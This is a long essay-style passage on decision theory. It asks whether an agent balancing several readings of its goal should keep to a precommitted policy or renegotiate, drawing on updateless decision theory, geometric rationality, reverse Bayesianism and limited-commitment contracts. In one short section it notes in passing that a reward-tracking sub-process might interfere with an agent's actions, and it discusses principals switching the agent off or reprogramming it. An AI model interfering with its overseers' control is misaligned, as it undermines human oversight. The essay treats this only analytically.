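Once an agent has chosen a policy for its readings, it can carry the policy out in full (*commitment*) or bargain again from its present situation and beliefs (*renegotiation*). Suppose it foresaw every possible observation when it chose, and the policy was Pareto-optimal. Then no later evidence can make a new bargain better under every reading. What remains of the policy is Pareto-optimal after every observation, provided that every reading still has positive weight.

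Suppose that after some history h the agent could change its plan and gain g₁ under one reading and g₂ under the other, with neither gain negative and at least one positive. It could have written the same change into the policy at the start, which would have raised expected utility under each reading j by gⱼ times the probability of reaching h under that reading's model. The original policy therefore wasn't Pareto-optimal.

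In the cake example, the policy gives Alice the whole cake if it is red. If both get nothing without a deal, a new Nash bargain splits the cake in half, because that gives a higher product of utilities (20 × 20 rather than 30 × 0). Alice loses 10 and Bob gains 20. Any new bargain that changes the results leaves someone worse off. Here it is the party the policy now favours, and the same is true when the library agent bargains again after heads.

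The proviso about weights matters because a policy can neglect a reading whose weight is zero, even where it could satisfy that reading better without satisfying the others less. A new bargain could then improve on the policy. If every model assigned the agent's observations a probability of zero, Critch and Russell's theorem places no limit on what the agent does next.

### The argument for commitment

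Renegotiation looks worse before the evidence arrives than after it. Alice loses 10 if a red cake is shared, and she gave red a probability of 0.9, so her expected loss from sharing a red cake is 9. Her expected gain from sharing a green cake is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Her net expected loss is therefore 7, and so is Bob's. Each expects 27 from a robot that keeps to the policy and 20 from one that renegotiates.

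The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judged at the start, the policy is better under every reading than bargaining again after each observation.
2. An agent that will bargain again won't carry out the policy, whatever it intends at the start.
3. An agent should act in whatever way is best by the starting judgement, even after the evidence has arrived.
4. So the agent should keep to the policy.

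The premise about foreseen renegotiation is hard to dispute. Critch and Russell themselves say that contracts that settle bets could make negotiations more successful only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

The policy is not always better under every reading, because an early Nash bargain can be worse than waiting under one of them. In the example, waiting was worth 5.5 under reading A and the early bargain was worth 4.5. An agent can avoid this by using the results of waiting as the disagreement point, so that it accepts an early plan only if the plan is at least as good as waiting under every reading. If no such plan improves on waiting, committing early has no benefit.

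The claim also depends on whose beliefs the agent uses. In the library example, the agent uses the same model of the coin for both readings. As long as the coin has nothing to do with which reading is correct, the agent expects 5 from the early plan and 2.75 from waiting under either reading. The cake policy, by contrast, appeals to both parties only because they disagree about the colour. An agent that judges all its readings by one model therefore has a good reason to keep the library policy but no such reason to adopt the cake policy.

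The remaining premise, about acting on the starting judgement, can also be questioned. Someone could agree that it is better to be an agent that keeps its policy but deny that such an agent acts well once the cake is red, because by then the robot's choice can't restore the chance of a green cake.

### Sophisticated, resolute and updateless choice

An agent that can foresee its own renegotiation may take it as given and choose the best plan that it will actually carry out. Decision theorists call this *sophisticated choice*. The sophisticated robot knows that it will share the cake whatever the colour, so it plans to share it. It would give something up to bind itself in advance, for example by locking the cake in a box that opens for Alice if the colour is red and for Bob if it is green. Without such a device, it has no reason to look at the colour.

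The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different approach, *resolute choice*, in which the agent follows a plan because it adopted that plan earlier. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) describes resolute people as taking account of the risks they have already borne, in a way that is consistent with their earliest choices. Its example is Machina's mother, who refuses to flip the coin again.

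| How the robot chooses | What it plans | What it does with a red cake | Expected utility for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiates without foreseeing it | Whole cake to the better forecaster | Cuts it in half | 20 |
| Sophisticated | Half each | Cuts it in half | 20 |
| Sophisticated, with a binding device that costs each party c | Whole cake to the better forecaster | Gives it to Alice | 27 − c |
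| Resolute | Whole cake to the better forecaster | Gives it to Alice | 27 |

A resolute agent gets the benefit of a binding device without using one. It treats its later choices as something it can settle now, whereas a sophisticated agent treats them as facts to predict. Whether an agent can settle its later choices in advance depends partly on how it works. A person may doubt their willpower, but a designer can build a machine that carries out a stored policy.

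*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, goes further. It treats the agent as a program that receives an input and returns an output. The agent chooses the output that would be best for that input as part of a complete policy, judged from its starting beliefs, instead of first updating its probabilities on the input. The agent can ignore any possibility that doesn't depend on its response to this input, so in ordinary decisions the theory agrees with updating.

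The two approaches lead to different choices in a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after heads. An agent that has updated on heads refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying earns an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

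The library agent is in a similar position after heads. Keeping to the policy gives up 0.5 under reading B, and the gain that would make up for this loss is in a case that didn't happen. A resolute agent keeps to the policy only if it adopted it before the flip. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before the flip, so it keeps to the policy even if it first thinks about the problem after the coin has landed.

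An agent that keeps to its policy can still learn. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that it can decide in advance to let a later action depend on later information, and will do so whenever its starting beliefs favour doing so. It may decline in other cases, for example if it expects other agents to exploit that dependence.

### Whether fairness should change with the facts

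An early form of the case for renegotiating appeared in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's 2010 post *If you don’t know the name of the game, just tell me*. In the post's example, two players can divide a few euros, and one of them will also have the chance to get an aircraft carrier, but nobody knows yet which one. If they agree beforehand that whoever has that chance takes the carrier, each expects half a carrier. If they wait to find out and then use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each expects only a quarter of a carrier, plus a little money.

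Armstrong advised fixing an exchange rate μ between the two utility functions and maximising U₁ + μU₂ in every game, "ignoring considerations of fairness or any other". Armstrong proved that any Pareto-optimal way of handling an uncertain game has this form. The result is close to Myerson's first theorem on timing, though Armstrong hadn't found it in the literature.

A commenter called Perplexed objected that if new information can change the players' tactics, it should also be able to change their idea of what is fair. Perplexed argued that people invented fairness so that agents with different aims could cooperate, and that if new facts point to a new bargain, the parties should strike it. Otherwise one of them may be left with no reason to cooperate except a commitment made when they knew less.

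Another commenter suggested a compromise that would split the exchange rate into a fixed conversion between units and a measure of how much each party matters in the deal, which the parties could bargain over each time. Armstrong answered that if the second part varies, the combined outcome is no longer Pareto-optimal, and that the parties lose utility with every change in μ. The library agent loses utility in this way when it bargains after the flip. Armstrong added that he was making a claim about idealised agents, not about how people do or should behave.

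Perplexed's argument is much weaker for readings of a goal, because they don't have to be persuaded to cooperate. But if securing cooperation is the only purpose of fairness, an agent has no reason to be fair to its readings at all. The remaining reason for balance is caution, which can seem to favour renegotiation. After heads, an agent following the library policy spends the whole day on reading A. If B is the correct reading, the day is wasted, whereas a new bargain would have achieved something.

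But the policy already accounts for the risk of a wasted day. Each reading's utility function should reflect how bad such a day would be, and if it doesn't, the agent should correct it before choosing a policy. Suppose the true utility under each reading is the square root of the gain, so the first units matter most. The best plan made before the flip then gives B 1/11 of the day after heads and A 1/11 of the day after tails. This plan is worth about 1.66 under each reading, compared with 1.47 for a new Nash bargain after the flip. Caution changes which policy is best, but the agent still does better by choosing it before the flip and keeping to it.

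### Obeying an old plan

Hayashi worries that if the only reason to carry out a plan is that somebody approved it in the past, the agent does no thinking in the present and is a "slave" of the past. Hayashi looks for a reason, based on people's welfare, why repaying a debt is right when it falls due, and considers the usual practical reasons insufficient. Those are that people who don't repay will be punished, and that nobody would have lent to them without expecting repayment. Hayashi's model for this is a court that looks back at what the parties did and could have agreed to, but makes its own judgement.

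The practical answer doesn't help an agent with several readings. Nobody lends to a reading or punishes it, and no reading made a promise that could bind the agent now. "You agreed to this" is a good reply to Benjamin because he took part in the coin flip, but it doesn't apply to reading B.

Hayashi's own answer, to keep the weights and update them consistently, does apply here, because the agent's present ranking then puts the policy first. In the library example, equal weights still favour a day on A after heads, so the agent can work for A without appealing to its earlier decision. It must refer to the original plan only when the weights produce a tie, as they did in the corridor example.

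A critic can then ask why the agent should still accept its weights. In the library case, a reasonable answer is that the weights are equal because nothing has favoured either reading. The question is harder to answer in the cake case. If the colour has no bearing on whose wishes the robot should follow, Alice has more weight after red only because she won a bet. When an agent can't give a present reason for its weights, the original policy is usually at fault.

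### Losers who cannot leave

When the parties are people, the one who loses may resist. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing, and he could take a slice anyway or switch the robot off. Critch and Russell note that principals usually remain in the agent's environment and may keep some control over the agent, which their model leaves out. A contract between people therefore needs enforcement, or terms that always leave each person with enough to lose by breaking it.

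This objection mostly fails for readings, because a reading can't switch off the agent that holds it. It does apply if the agent represents each reading by a separate learning process that can influence its actions, since a process that predicts no further reward may start to interfere. It also applies if people favor particular readings. An engineer who is convinced that B is correct can reprogram an agent that has spent the whole day on A.

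The lack of an exit also removes one argument for commitment. People who keep an unwelcome bargain build trust, which makes later bargains possible, but an agent doesn't need to earn the trust of its own readings. The case for commitment rests entirely on the policy's expected value under each reading, and so on the beliefs the agent uses to calculate that value.

### How far back the agent should go

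Those beliefs have to come from some particular moment, and it isn't obvious which. Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* illustrates the difficulty. A machine that values only paperclips controls a universe that could hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. It learns that it has control because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, a machine that values only staples would have controlled a universe that could hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

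The staples machine now asks for control. It points out that before either machine knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand over control whatever the digit turned out to be. That deal would have given the paperclip machine a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰.

The deal resembles the one in the library, except that it depends on a digit of pi, which, unlike the result of a coin toss, could not have been different. Dai asks whether, if the paperclip machine should honour a bargain it would have made without knowing this digit, it should also honour one it would have made without knowing the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

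One commenter argued for handing over control, using the case of a machine that must write a successor program before it has worked out the digit. Deciding whether the successor will cooperate then means accepting or refusing a bet on the digit at excellent odds. Another commenter replied that both machines can calculate the digit, so they should use it and ignore the world where it is even. The second commenter later changed position more than once, and both that commenter and Dai admitted to being confused.

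The starting date matters even in simple cases. The library agent's implied weights on A and B are 1:3 if it first bargains when heads has a probability of 0.75, and 1:1 if it goes back to the time when the probability was 0.5. If it later had to choose between gaining 2 under A and gaining 1 under B, it would choose B with the first weights and A with the second.

A resolute agent's natural starting point is the moment it adopted its policy. An updateless agent has to choose a starting point, because the principle that it should act on its starting beliefs doesn't specify which beliefs those are. For an agent with several readings of its goal, the most defensible choice may be when it first had them, since before that there was nothing to bargain over. But this choice is a convention, and an agent that discovered its readings late would treat more of the evidence as settled.

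Dai also describes two people building an AI together. They could fix weights on their utility functions now, although those weights will probably look wrong once they learn what the AI can do. Or they could program in both utility functions and let the AI bargain later, when it knows more. A commenter applied the same idea to one person with conflicting selves, who might be better off keeping them separate until more is known.

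Keeping the readings separate is sensible, but it doesn't require a late bargain. A policy can say in advance how the agent should respond to whatever it learns about its own abilities. An unexpected set of options also doesn't show that the weights were wrong. By Myerson's theorem, adjusting the weights to suit each set of options makes the overall result inefficient.

### Geometric rationality

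The replies so far defend commitment by turning the bargain into a weighted sum. Scott Garrabrant defends keeping the Nash-style rule itself, under the name *geometric rationality*. A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions, each with a share pᵢ, and ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of their expected values:

E[U₁]^p₁ × E[U₂]^p₂ × … × E[Uₙ]^pₙ

This is the Nash product, with shares as bargaining powers and a disagreement point of zero. It sometimes ranks a coin flip above both of its possible outcomes, which no expected-utility maximiser does.

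Garrabrant therefore rejects one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, *independence*. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers B to A must also prefer a lottery between B and C to a lottery between A and C, when C has the same probability in both. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. The figures below illustrate the example with equal shares.

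| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

If California (worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob) weren't a possibility, the couple would choose Boston. Because it is, they plan to go to Atlanta if the job falls through, which violates independence.

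The standard objection is that a trader could exploit the couple. Once they learn that there is no job, the trader offers to change Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They said they preferred Boston, so they should accept, and they would then have paid a penny for a plan they had rejected. Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse the offer. They still take into account the 80% of cases in which Bob would have done very well, and Bob accepts a loss in this one. They would act the same way even if they had never discussed Atlanta and Boston before the job fell through, so Garrabrant calls them updateless.

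Critics have suggested ways to save the axiom. The couple could count "Atlanta after missing the job" and "Atlanta with no job in prospect" as different outcomes, much as Hammond does for the mother's coin flip. Or Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they move to Boston, an arrangement both might prefer to Atlanta. Garrabrant assumes that efficient compensation isn't possible, which is fair for readings of a goal, since the agent can make up for a loss under one reading only by doing more of what that reading favors.

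Garrabrant thinks individuals can reasonably treat their own conflicting preferences this way. *Solving for the optimal work-life balance with geometric rationality* gives the example of someone who wants partly to improve the world and partly to play video games. The two parts bargain across the situations the person might have been in. The person then works hard if they turn out to be unusually well placed to do good, and otherwise mostly plays games.

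The defence works against the trader, but it makes the couple's ranking of Atlanta and Boston depend on a job that no longer exists, so they need a record of missed gains, as under Hayashi's exponential rule. They could reach the same decision by keeping the weights implied by their plan, 1/2.2 for Alice and 1/8.2 for Bob, which value Atlanta at about 1.49 and Boston at 1.40. For an agent that chooses one complete policy and never departs from it, rejecting independence therefore affects how it chose the weights but not what it does afterwards.

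### A Nash bargain inside an updateless agent

Abram Demski combines the two ideas. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues for a version of updateless decision theory that draws on *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. That paper studies agents that become aware of possibilities they had overlooked. A later post, *Geometric UDT*, gives a formula and applies it to uncertainty about values.

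Demski's example is a machine that will fill the universe with either rainbows or puppies. People are equally likely to value one or the other, and the machine will find out which within three seconds of starting. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. In the simplest version, an updateless machine waits and makes whatever people value, which is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth only 50.

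The result changes if each candidate utility function also assigns value to what happens in the world where the other is correct. Demski calls such functions "nosy neighbors". If each function gives both worlds equal weight, the values are as follows.

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
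| Make what people turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless machine that maximises the average will now always make rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies. Commitment is least attractive here, because the machine ignores conclusive evidence about its own goal.

Demski's remedy is a Nash bargain between the hypotheses, struck once at the start. The disagreement point is the policy π₀ that an updating agent would follow, and the machine chooses the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses i, of

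Eᵢ[Uᵢ; π] − Eᵢ[Uᵢ; π₀]

among policies that leave no hypothesis worse off. In the example, π₀ gives 100 and 90. No policy improves on one of these figures without lowering the other, so the machine makes what people value.

In general, the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, so it maximises expected utility for some set of starting probabilities. Demski calls these the "fair prior" and distinguishes them from the "honest prior", the machine's real probabilities. Here the fair prior gives rainbows about 47% and puppies about 53%, and all three policies have the same expected utility under it.

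In the library example, if π₀ is a new bargain after the flip, the formula starts from 2.75 under each reading and ends at the early plan, which is worth 5 under each. In the example where waiting gives 5.5 and 3.5, the formula leaves those values unchanged. So the objection that an early bargain can leave a reading worse off than waiting no longer applies. But if each party is judged by their own beliefs, the formula still selects the cake bet, so it doesn't solve the problem of agreements that depend on contradictory beliefs.

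Choosing the disagreement point is a general problem for hypothetical bargains. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents who are too far apart to communicate but cooperate because they reason alike. Since they never negotiate, Treutlein finds it unclear what should count as failing to agree. One option is for each agent to choose its default as a threat, but the resulting bargain can leave some agents worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. Threats serve no purpose between readings of a goal, so an updating policy is a more natural default.

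A commenter on Demski's post argued that if both utility functions give both worlds equal weight, it doesn't matter which world the machine is in, so it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that maximising the average is right if the even odds describe people's preferences. If the odds instead represent uncertainty about what people truly value, Demski wants a guarantee that holds whatever those values turn out to be.

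The second interpretation fits an agent that is unsure how to read its goal. But the guarantee is only relative to the updating agent. If rainbows are correct, always making rainbows is worth 200 and Demski's policy is worth 100, so the agent gives up 100 to protect against misreading the goal. Demski also points out that the formula fails when one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, because any gain for one is a loss for the other and the product is always zero. If the agent considers a wide range of utility functions, each may have an opposite, and in that case no policy improves on the default.

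### What people do when they can revise

These arguments don't settle whether people regard such reversals as mistakes. Andreoni and colleagues tested this with 702 participants in a university laboratory. In each task, a draw from 20 lottery tickets determined which of two poor Kenyan families would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets between the families, and the participant divided the other ten. In some rounds, participants then learned whether the winning ticket was one of theirs, but not which ticket it was, and were unexpectedly allowed to divide their tickets again.

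If the computer has given all ten of its tickets to family A, a participant who wants the families to have equal chances gives all ten of theirs to family B. If they then learn that one of their own tickets has won, equal chances require splitting their ten tickets five and five. But a participant who makes both choices gives family A an overall chance of 75%.

Most participants made changes of this kind. Those who had seen only ordinary tasks before the first surprise revised 68.3% of their choices, and 78.9% of these participants revised at least once. Across the four main groups, 44.3% of choices went from equal chances at the start to an equal division of the remaining tickets. Only 17.2% began with equal chances and stayed there, as a resolute person's choices would. Experience with both kinds of task made little difference.

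After four rounds that allowed revisions, the researchers let 72 participants commit to their choices in the next four by giving up the chance to revise. Participants chose commitment 40.6% of the time and flexibility 30.2% of the time, and were indifferent in the rest. This overall lead is weak evidence for commitment because preferences varied with past revisions. Participants who had never revised chose commitment more than 65% of the time. Those who had switched from one kind of equality to the other at both opportunities chose it only 17% of the time, and chose flexibility more than half the time. When participants kept the chance to revise, they used it in 85.4% of cases.

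In another test, 46 participants wrote instructions in advance for the case where one of their tickets won. Someone who regretted later revisions would have repeated the original division, but 57% of the instructions divided the tickets equally and 16% kept the overall chances equal. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most commonly have a stable preference for a simple rule, equalising whatever chances remain, and are not suffering a lapse they want to prevent. Several participants said they had used the same logic both times.

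The experiment shows that many people endorse renegotiation, at least when they are dividing something between strangers. It doesn't test the main argument for commitment, because renegotiating wasted nothing. One family always received the full $10, and the revisions only moved some of the chance of winning from one family to the other. In the library, renegotiating would lose almost half the expected gain under both readings, and nobody has shown that people would still want to revise if they saw that loss.

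## Partial commitment, and changes that no policy foresaw

The argument for keeping to a policy assumes that the agent foresaw every possible observation when it chose. But an agent can discover something that its old world model couldn't describe. Suppose the coin has landed heads and the library agent, while tidying the display hall, finds a computer that holds an electronic catalogue. Its policy has instructions for heads and for tails but none for the catalogue, so the agent can't settle whether to work on the catalogue by keeping to the policy.

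The discovery can also change the list of readings. Reading B, under which people should be able to find books easily, readily extends to the catalogue. Under reading A, the shelves should be neat, but a catalogue has no shelves. The agent must translate A anew, as in any ontological crisis, or accept that A doesn't rank work on the catalogue. It may also think of a new reading, C, for example that its designer wanted the collection protected from damage.

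### Why a new reading gets no weight

Reading C had no starting weight, so its likelihood had nothing to multiply. If the agent treats the missing weight as zero, weight shifting can never raise it.

A weight of zero on C would also misdescribe the agent's earlier view. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that an agent that gives an event zero probability would be willing to bet everything it owns against it, whereas an agent that has never conceived of the event has no view about it or its opposite. Likewise, an agent with no weight on C has not necessarily considered C and rejected it.

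Critch's theorem doesn't determine a starting weight for C, because it takes the list of parties as given. Ties aside, a policy that ignores C is still Pareto-optimal when C joins the list, just as a policy that ignored Bob was. The agent therefore has to choose the weight after C joins.

It also has to decide how much to credit C's model for fitting evidence that the agent has already seen. Suppose the cake robot has seen ten colour signals, six red and four green. Alice's 60/40 model gave that exact sequence a probability of about 0.0012. A new model on which the sequence had to come out that way gives it a probability of 1, so the evidence would favour the new model by about 840 to 1. But someone could have built such a model for any of the 1,024 possible sequences. If those 1,024 models share one starting weight equally, the advantage disappears. A new model should start with the weight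 it would have had before the evidence, which is hard to judge when the evidence prompted someone to propose the model.

### Reverse Bayesianism

The main account of how beliefs should change when new possibilities appear is *reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010). Ordinary updating removes possibilities and keeps the relative probabilities of those that remain. Reverse Bayesianism likewise keeps the relative probabilities of the existing possibilities when new ones are added.

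They define a state of the world as a full list of what each available action would lead to. With two actions and two possible results, there are 2² = 4 states. If the decision-maker discovers a third result, there are 3² = 9 states, including the original four. If the decision-maker instead discovers a third action, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each original state splits into two, one for each result the new action might have.

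Karni and Vierø assume that the decision-maker maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and ranks lotteries over the old results as before. They also assume that the discovery doesn't affect choices between actions that differ only in the old states. It follows that for any two old states s and t with positive probability,

P⁺(s) / P⁺(t) = P(s) / P(t)

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. When a new action splits the old states, the rule applies to the total probability of each one's parts.

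This theorem concerns one decision-maker's probabilities, so using it for weights on readings is an analogy. The analogy fits best when a weight represents the probability that a reading is correct. If A has a weight of 2/3 and B has 1/3, and the agent gives C a quarter of the total, A and B fall to 1/2 and 1/4, keeping their 2:1 ratio. If B turns out to have two versions, they share B's weight, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining model.

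The rule doesn't determine how much weight C should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine starting probabilities either. That is fair, but the agent still doesn't know how much weight to give C.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out states the decision-maker once thought possible. A reading that loses its meaning looks similar to a ruled-out state, and the agent could divide its weight among the other readings in proportion to their existing weights. It would be better to look first for new translations of that reading and let them share its weight, because discovering that a catalogue has no shelves isn't evidence that the designer never wanted neatness.

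### When a discovery should change the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality. In one example, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something that had never occurred to you, that they may be planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely relative to their simply being warm friends, even though you were already aware of both those possibilities.

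In a second example, you split old possibilities. You think a cinema may be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and then realise that the language could be easy or difficult. You expect the cinema's simple-minded owner to choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose, for illustration, that you began at 50% for each genre and now think the language is 80% likely to be easy. If 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%.

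A defender of the rule can divide such cases into two steps. Awareness grows in the first step while the old ratios stay fixed, and the person learns something in the second. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because the learning in the second step would have no clear cause. The objection matters less for a machine, where the two steps may just be a convenient way to organise a calculation. But in these examples the ratios change only in the second step, and the rule gives no guidance about that step.

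The library agent faces the same problem. A designer who paid for an electronic catalogue probably cared about finding books, so the discovery supports B over A. Keeping the old ratio is reasonable only when the new concept has no bearing on which of the old readings is correct.

Schipper describes a further problem for an agent that is slightly unsure of its starting probabilities and acts on whichever set it thinks is most likely to be right. Suppose it gives 90% to one set of probabilities and 10% to another. When its awareness grows, the first set has ten possible extensions, each with 9%, while the second has one, with 10%. The agent now acts on the extension of the second set, even though it has learned nothing against the first. An agent that averaged the sets would avoid this. Similarly, an agent that always followed its most heavily weighted reading of a goal could abandon that reading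 just because it discovered that the reading had ten versions.

### Agreements with gaps

Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't cover every case. Most are, because nobody can list everything that might happen. An employment contract usually leaves the choice of daily tasks to the employer. Other contracts have a default rule for gaps or leave the parties to renegotiate. An agent with several readings of its goal has no employer or court to fill a gap unless its designers remain available, but it can choose a procedure for filling gaps before it knows what they will be.

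Some discoveries make it impossible for an agent to follow its original policy exactly. Macé and colleagues mention an agent that learns a rule forbids its planned action. It could then carry out the nearest available policy, by some measure, or reconsider the plan. Either way, it has to decide how much of the original policy to keep.

### Weights with a floor

Economists have studied partial commitment in villages where farmers help one another through bad harvests and no court enforces the arrangement. In *Informal Insurance Arrangements in Village Economies*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (1997) built on earlier work by Thomas and Worrall to find the best arrangement between two households when either can leave. A household that leaves loses future help and may face a social penalty. For the arrangement to last, staying must always be worth at least as much to each household as leaving, including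 future gains and losses. The value of leaving is the household's *floor*, and an arrangement that respects such floors has *limited commitment*.

For each possible state of the harvests, there is a range of relative weights at which neither household would leave. Under the best arrangement, last period's weights stay the same if they are within that range. Otherwise, they move to the nearest end of it, which is the smallest change that keeps both households from falling below their floors.

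An example from *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993) illustrates the rule. In each period, a fair coin decides which of two households gets the whole harvest of 1. Utility is the square root of consumption, and each period counts half as much as the one before. Sharing equally forever is worth about 1.41 to each household. But a household that has just received the harvest can leave and get 1 now plus an expected 0.5 later, a total of 1.5, so it would leave rather than share equally.

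The smallest share that keeps this household in the arrangement is 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for the other. The implied weights move from 1:1 to 4:3 in favour of the household with the harvest, and to 3:4 when the other household has the harvest. Average utility per period is 0.70, compared with 0.71 under equal sharing and 0.50 if each household is on its own, so in this case partial commitment gets nearly all the benefit of full commitment.

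The weights can eventually stop moving. Kocherlakota proved that if some fixed division would satisfy both households in every state, any efficient arrangement eventually settles on such a division. In the example, such a division exists only if each period counts at least 0.59 times as much as the one before. If no fixed division is acceptable, the weights keep fluctuating forever.

Limited commitment also requires less memory than full commitment. Once a floor has forced the weights to move, what happens next depends on the present state, not on earlier history. Ligon and colleagues compare this to a loan that the lender sometimes forgives. They tested the theory on income and consumption data from three villages in southern India. Both of their limited-commitment models fitted better than full insurance in all three villages, although the one with changing weights predicted more insurance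 than the households had. The fit is some evidence that people partly keep agreements in this way, but it has no bearing on whether readings should have floors.

The agent still needs some record of the past. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) shows that when a plan must satisfy conditions on what the parties can expect later, its solution doesn't obey Bellman's equation, so the agent can't simply solve the rest of the problem from its present state. Adding a variable that summarises past commitments restores a step-by-step method, and in the village example the relative weights can serve as that variable.

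For readings with their own models, a floor changes the weight-shifting formula in one place. If reading i would fall below its floor after history h, its weight becomes

wᵢLᵢ(h) + μᵢ(h)

where μᵢ(h) is the smallest addition that lets the agent meet the floor. When the floor already holds, μᵢ(h) is zero. Later likelihoods then multiply the raised weight.

### A floor under the loser of the cake bet

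Suppose the cake robot guarantees the loser an expected utility of 10. After a red cake, Alice's and Bob's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so without the guarantee Alice would get the whole cake. To give Bob 10, the robot flips a coin to decide whether to cut the cake in half or give it all to Alice. Bob then expects 0.5 × 20 = 10 and Alice expects 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25. Before the robot sees the colour, Alice expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5, and so does Bob. This is between the 20 they would each get from sharing and the 27 they would each expect from the full bet.

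Bob's weight has to rise by 0.35, from 0.1 to 0.45. Alice's weight is then exactly twice his, so sharing and giving her everything tie, and the floor determines how often the robot does each. Raising the floor by one unit lowers what each party initially expects by the same 0.35, so with a floor of f, each initially expects 27 − 0.35f.

In return, the parties are better protected if their models are wrong. The table shows what Alice can expect on average if red is as likely as she thinks, if it has only an even chance, and if she has the colours' probabilities the wrong way round.

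| Floor for the loser | Red has probability 0.9 | Red has probability 0.5 | Red has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| 20 (always share) | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If Alice and Bob are readings, the last column could describe a reading that a designer happened to pair with a bad model. Without a floor, that accident would leave the reading with almost nothing.

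A floor of 10 is never the best choice for an agent that knows how likely red is. If red has probability p, a floor of f changes Alice's expected utility by f(1 − 1.5p), so the agent should have no floor when p is above 2/3 and the highest possible floor when it is below. An intermediate floor like 10 makes sense for an agent that doesn't trust any single value of p and wants to limit the loss either way.

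The guarantee also holds only on average, because half the time the robot's coin still leaves the loser with nothing. If the robot must also meet the floor after the coin has landed, it has to share every time, and the benefit of the bet disappears. A lottery is easier to accept if the robot divides a cake every day, because good and bad days then tend to balance out.

Since readings can't leave, somebody has to choose their floors. *Geometric UDT* suggests that the default policy could pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and act on it. If the robot used this as a floor after each observation, and treated the model weights as probabilities for the readings, Bob would get 0.1 × 30 = 3 after a red cake. But this floor falls with the reading's likelihood, so it would give little protection to a reading tied to a bad model, which needs it most.

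A fixed floor avoids that problem but can become impossible to meet as the agent discovers new readings. If the robot can only cut the cake in half, it can guarantee four claimants an expected 10 each by giving each of them half the cake half the time, but it can't do this for five. An agent with fixed floors therefore needs either a limit on how many readings can have a floor or a rule for lowering the floors when it discovers more readings.

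### Changes that every reading can accept

Another compromise is to keep to the policy unless every reading would gain from a change, or at least lose nothing. A contract is *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would never all prefer to replace what remains of it. As van Damme and Lang (2024) note in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, parties who can't commit themselves will want to replace an inefficient outcome when they see it, and if they foresee this, they may reject the original arrangement.

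Definitions of renegotiation-proofness differ in strictness. Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) requires both present and expected future payoffs to be close to Pareto-optimal after every history, including histories that should never occur. An older definition by Farrell and Maskin compares the remaining agreement only with other renegotiation-proof agreements. Both definitions rule out some threats to destroy value. People sometimes need such threats to deter bad behaviour, but they aren't needed when combining readings of a goal.

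If a policy is Pareto-optimal, none of the options the agent foresaw would improve on it for one reading without making things worse for another. Permission to make such improvements therefore matters only when new options appear. Suppose the coin lands heads and the library agent is due to gain (10, 0). If it then finds a label printer that would let it gain (10, 3), it should use the printer. But if it finds a new way of arranging the shelves that would gain (8, 9), the rule forbids the change because reading A would lose 2.

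That refusal can lower the expected gain under both readings. Suppose a similar discovery after tails would gain 9 more under A and 2 less under B. Before the flip, a rule that accepted both changes would raise each reading's expected gain by (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5. The agent can adopt such a rule without foreseeing either discovery, by deciding at the start to accept any new option that raises the weighted sum under its policy's equal weights. This gets the larger gain but, unlike a rule that requires every reading to accept the change, it needs a scale for comparing the readings.

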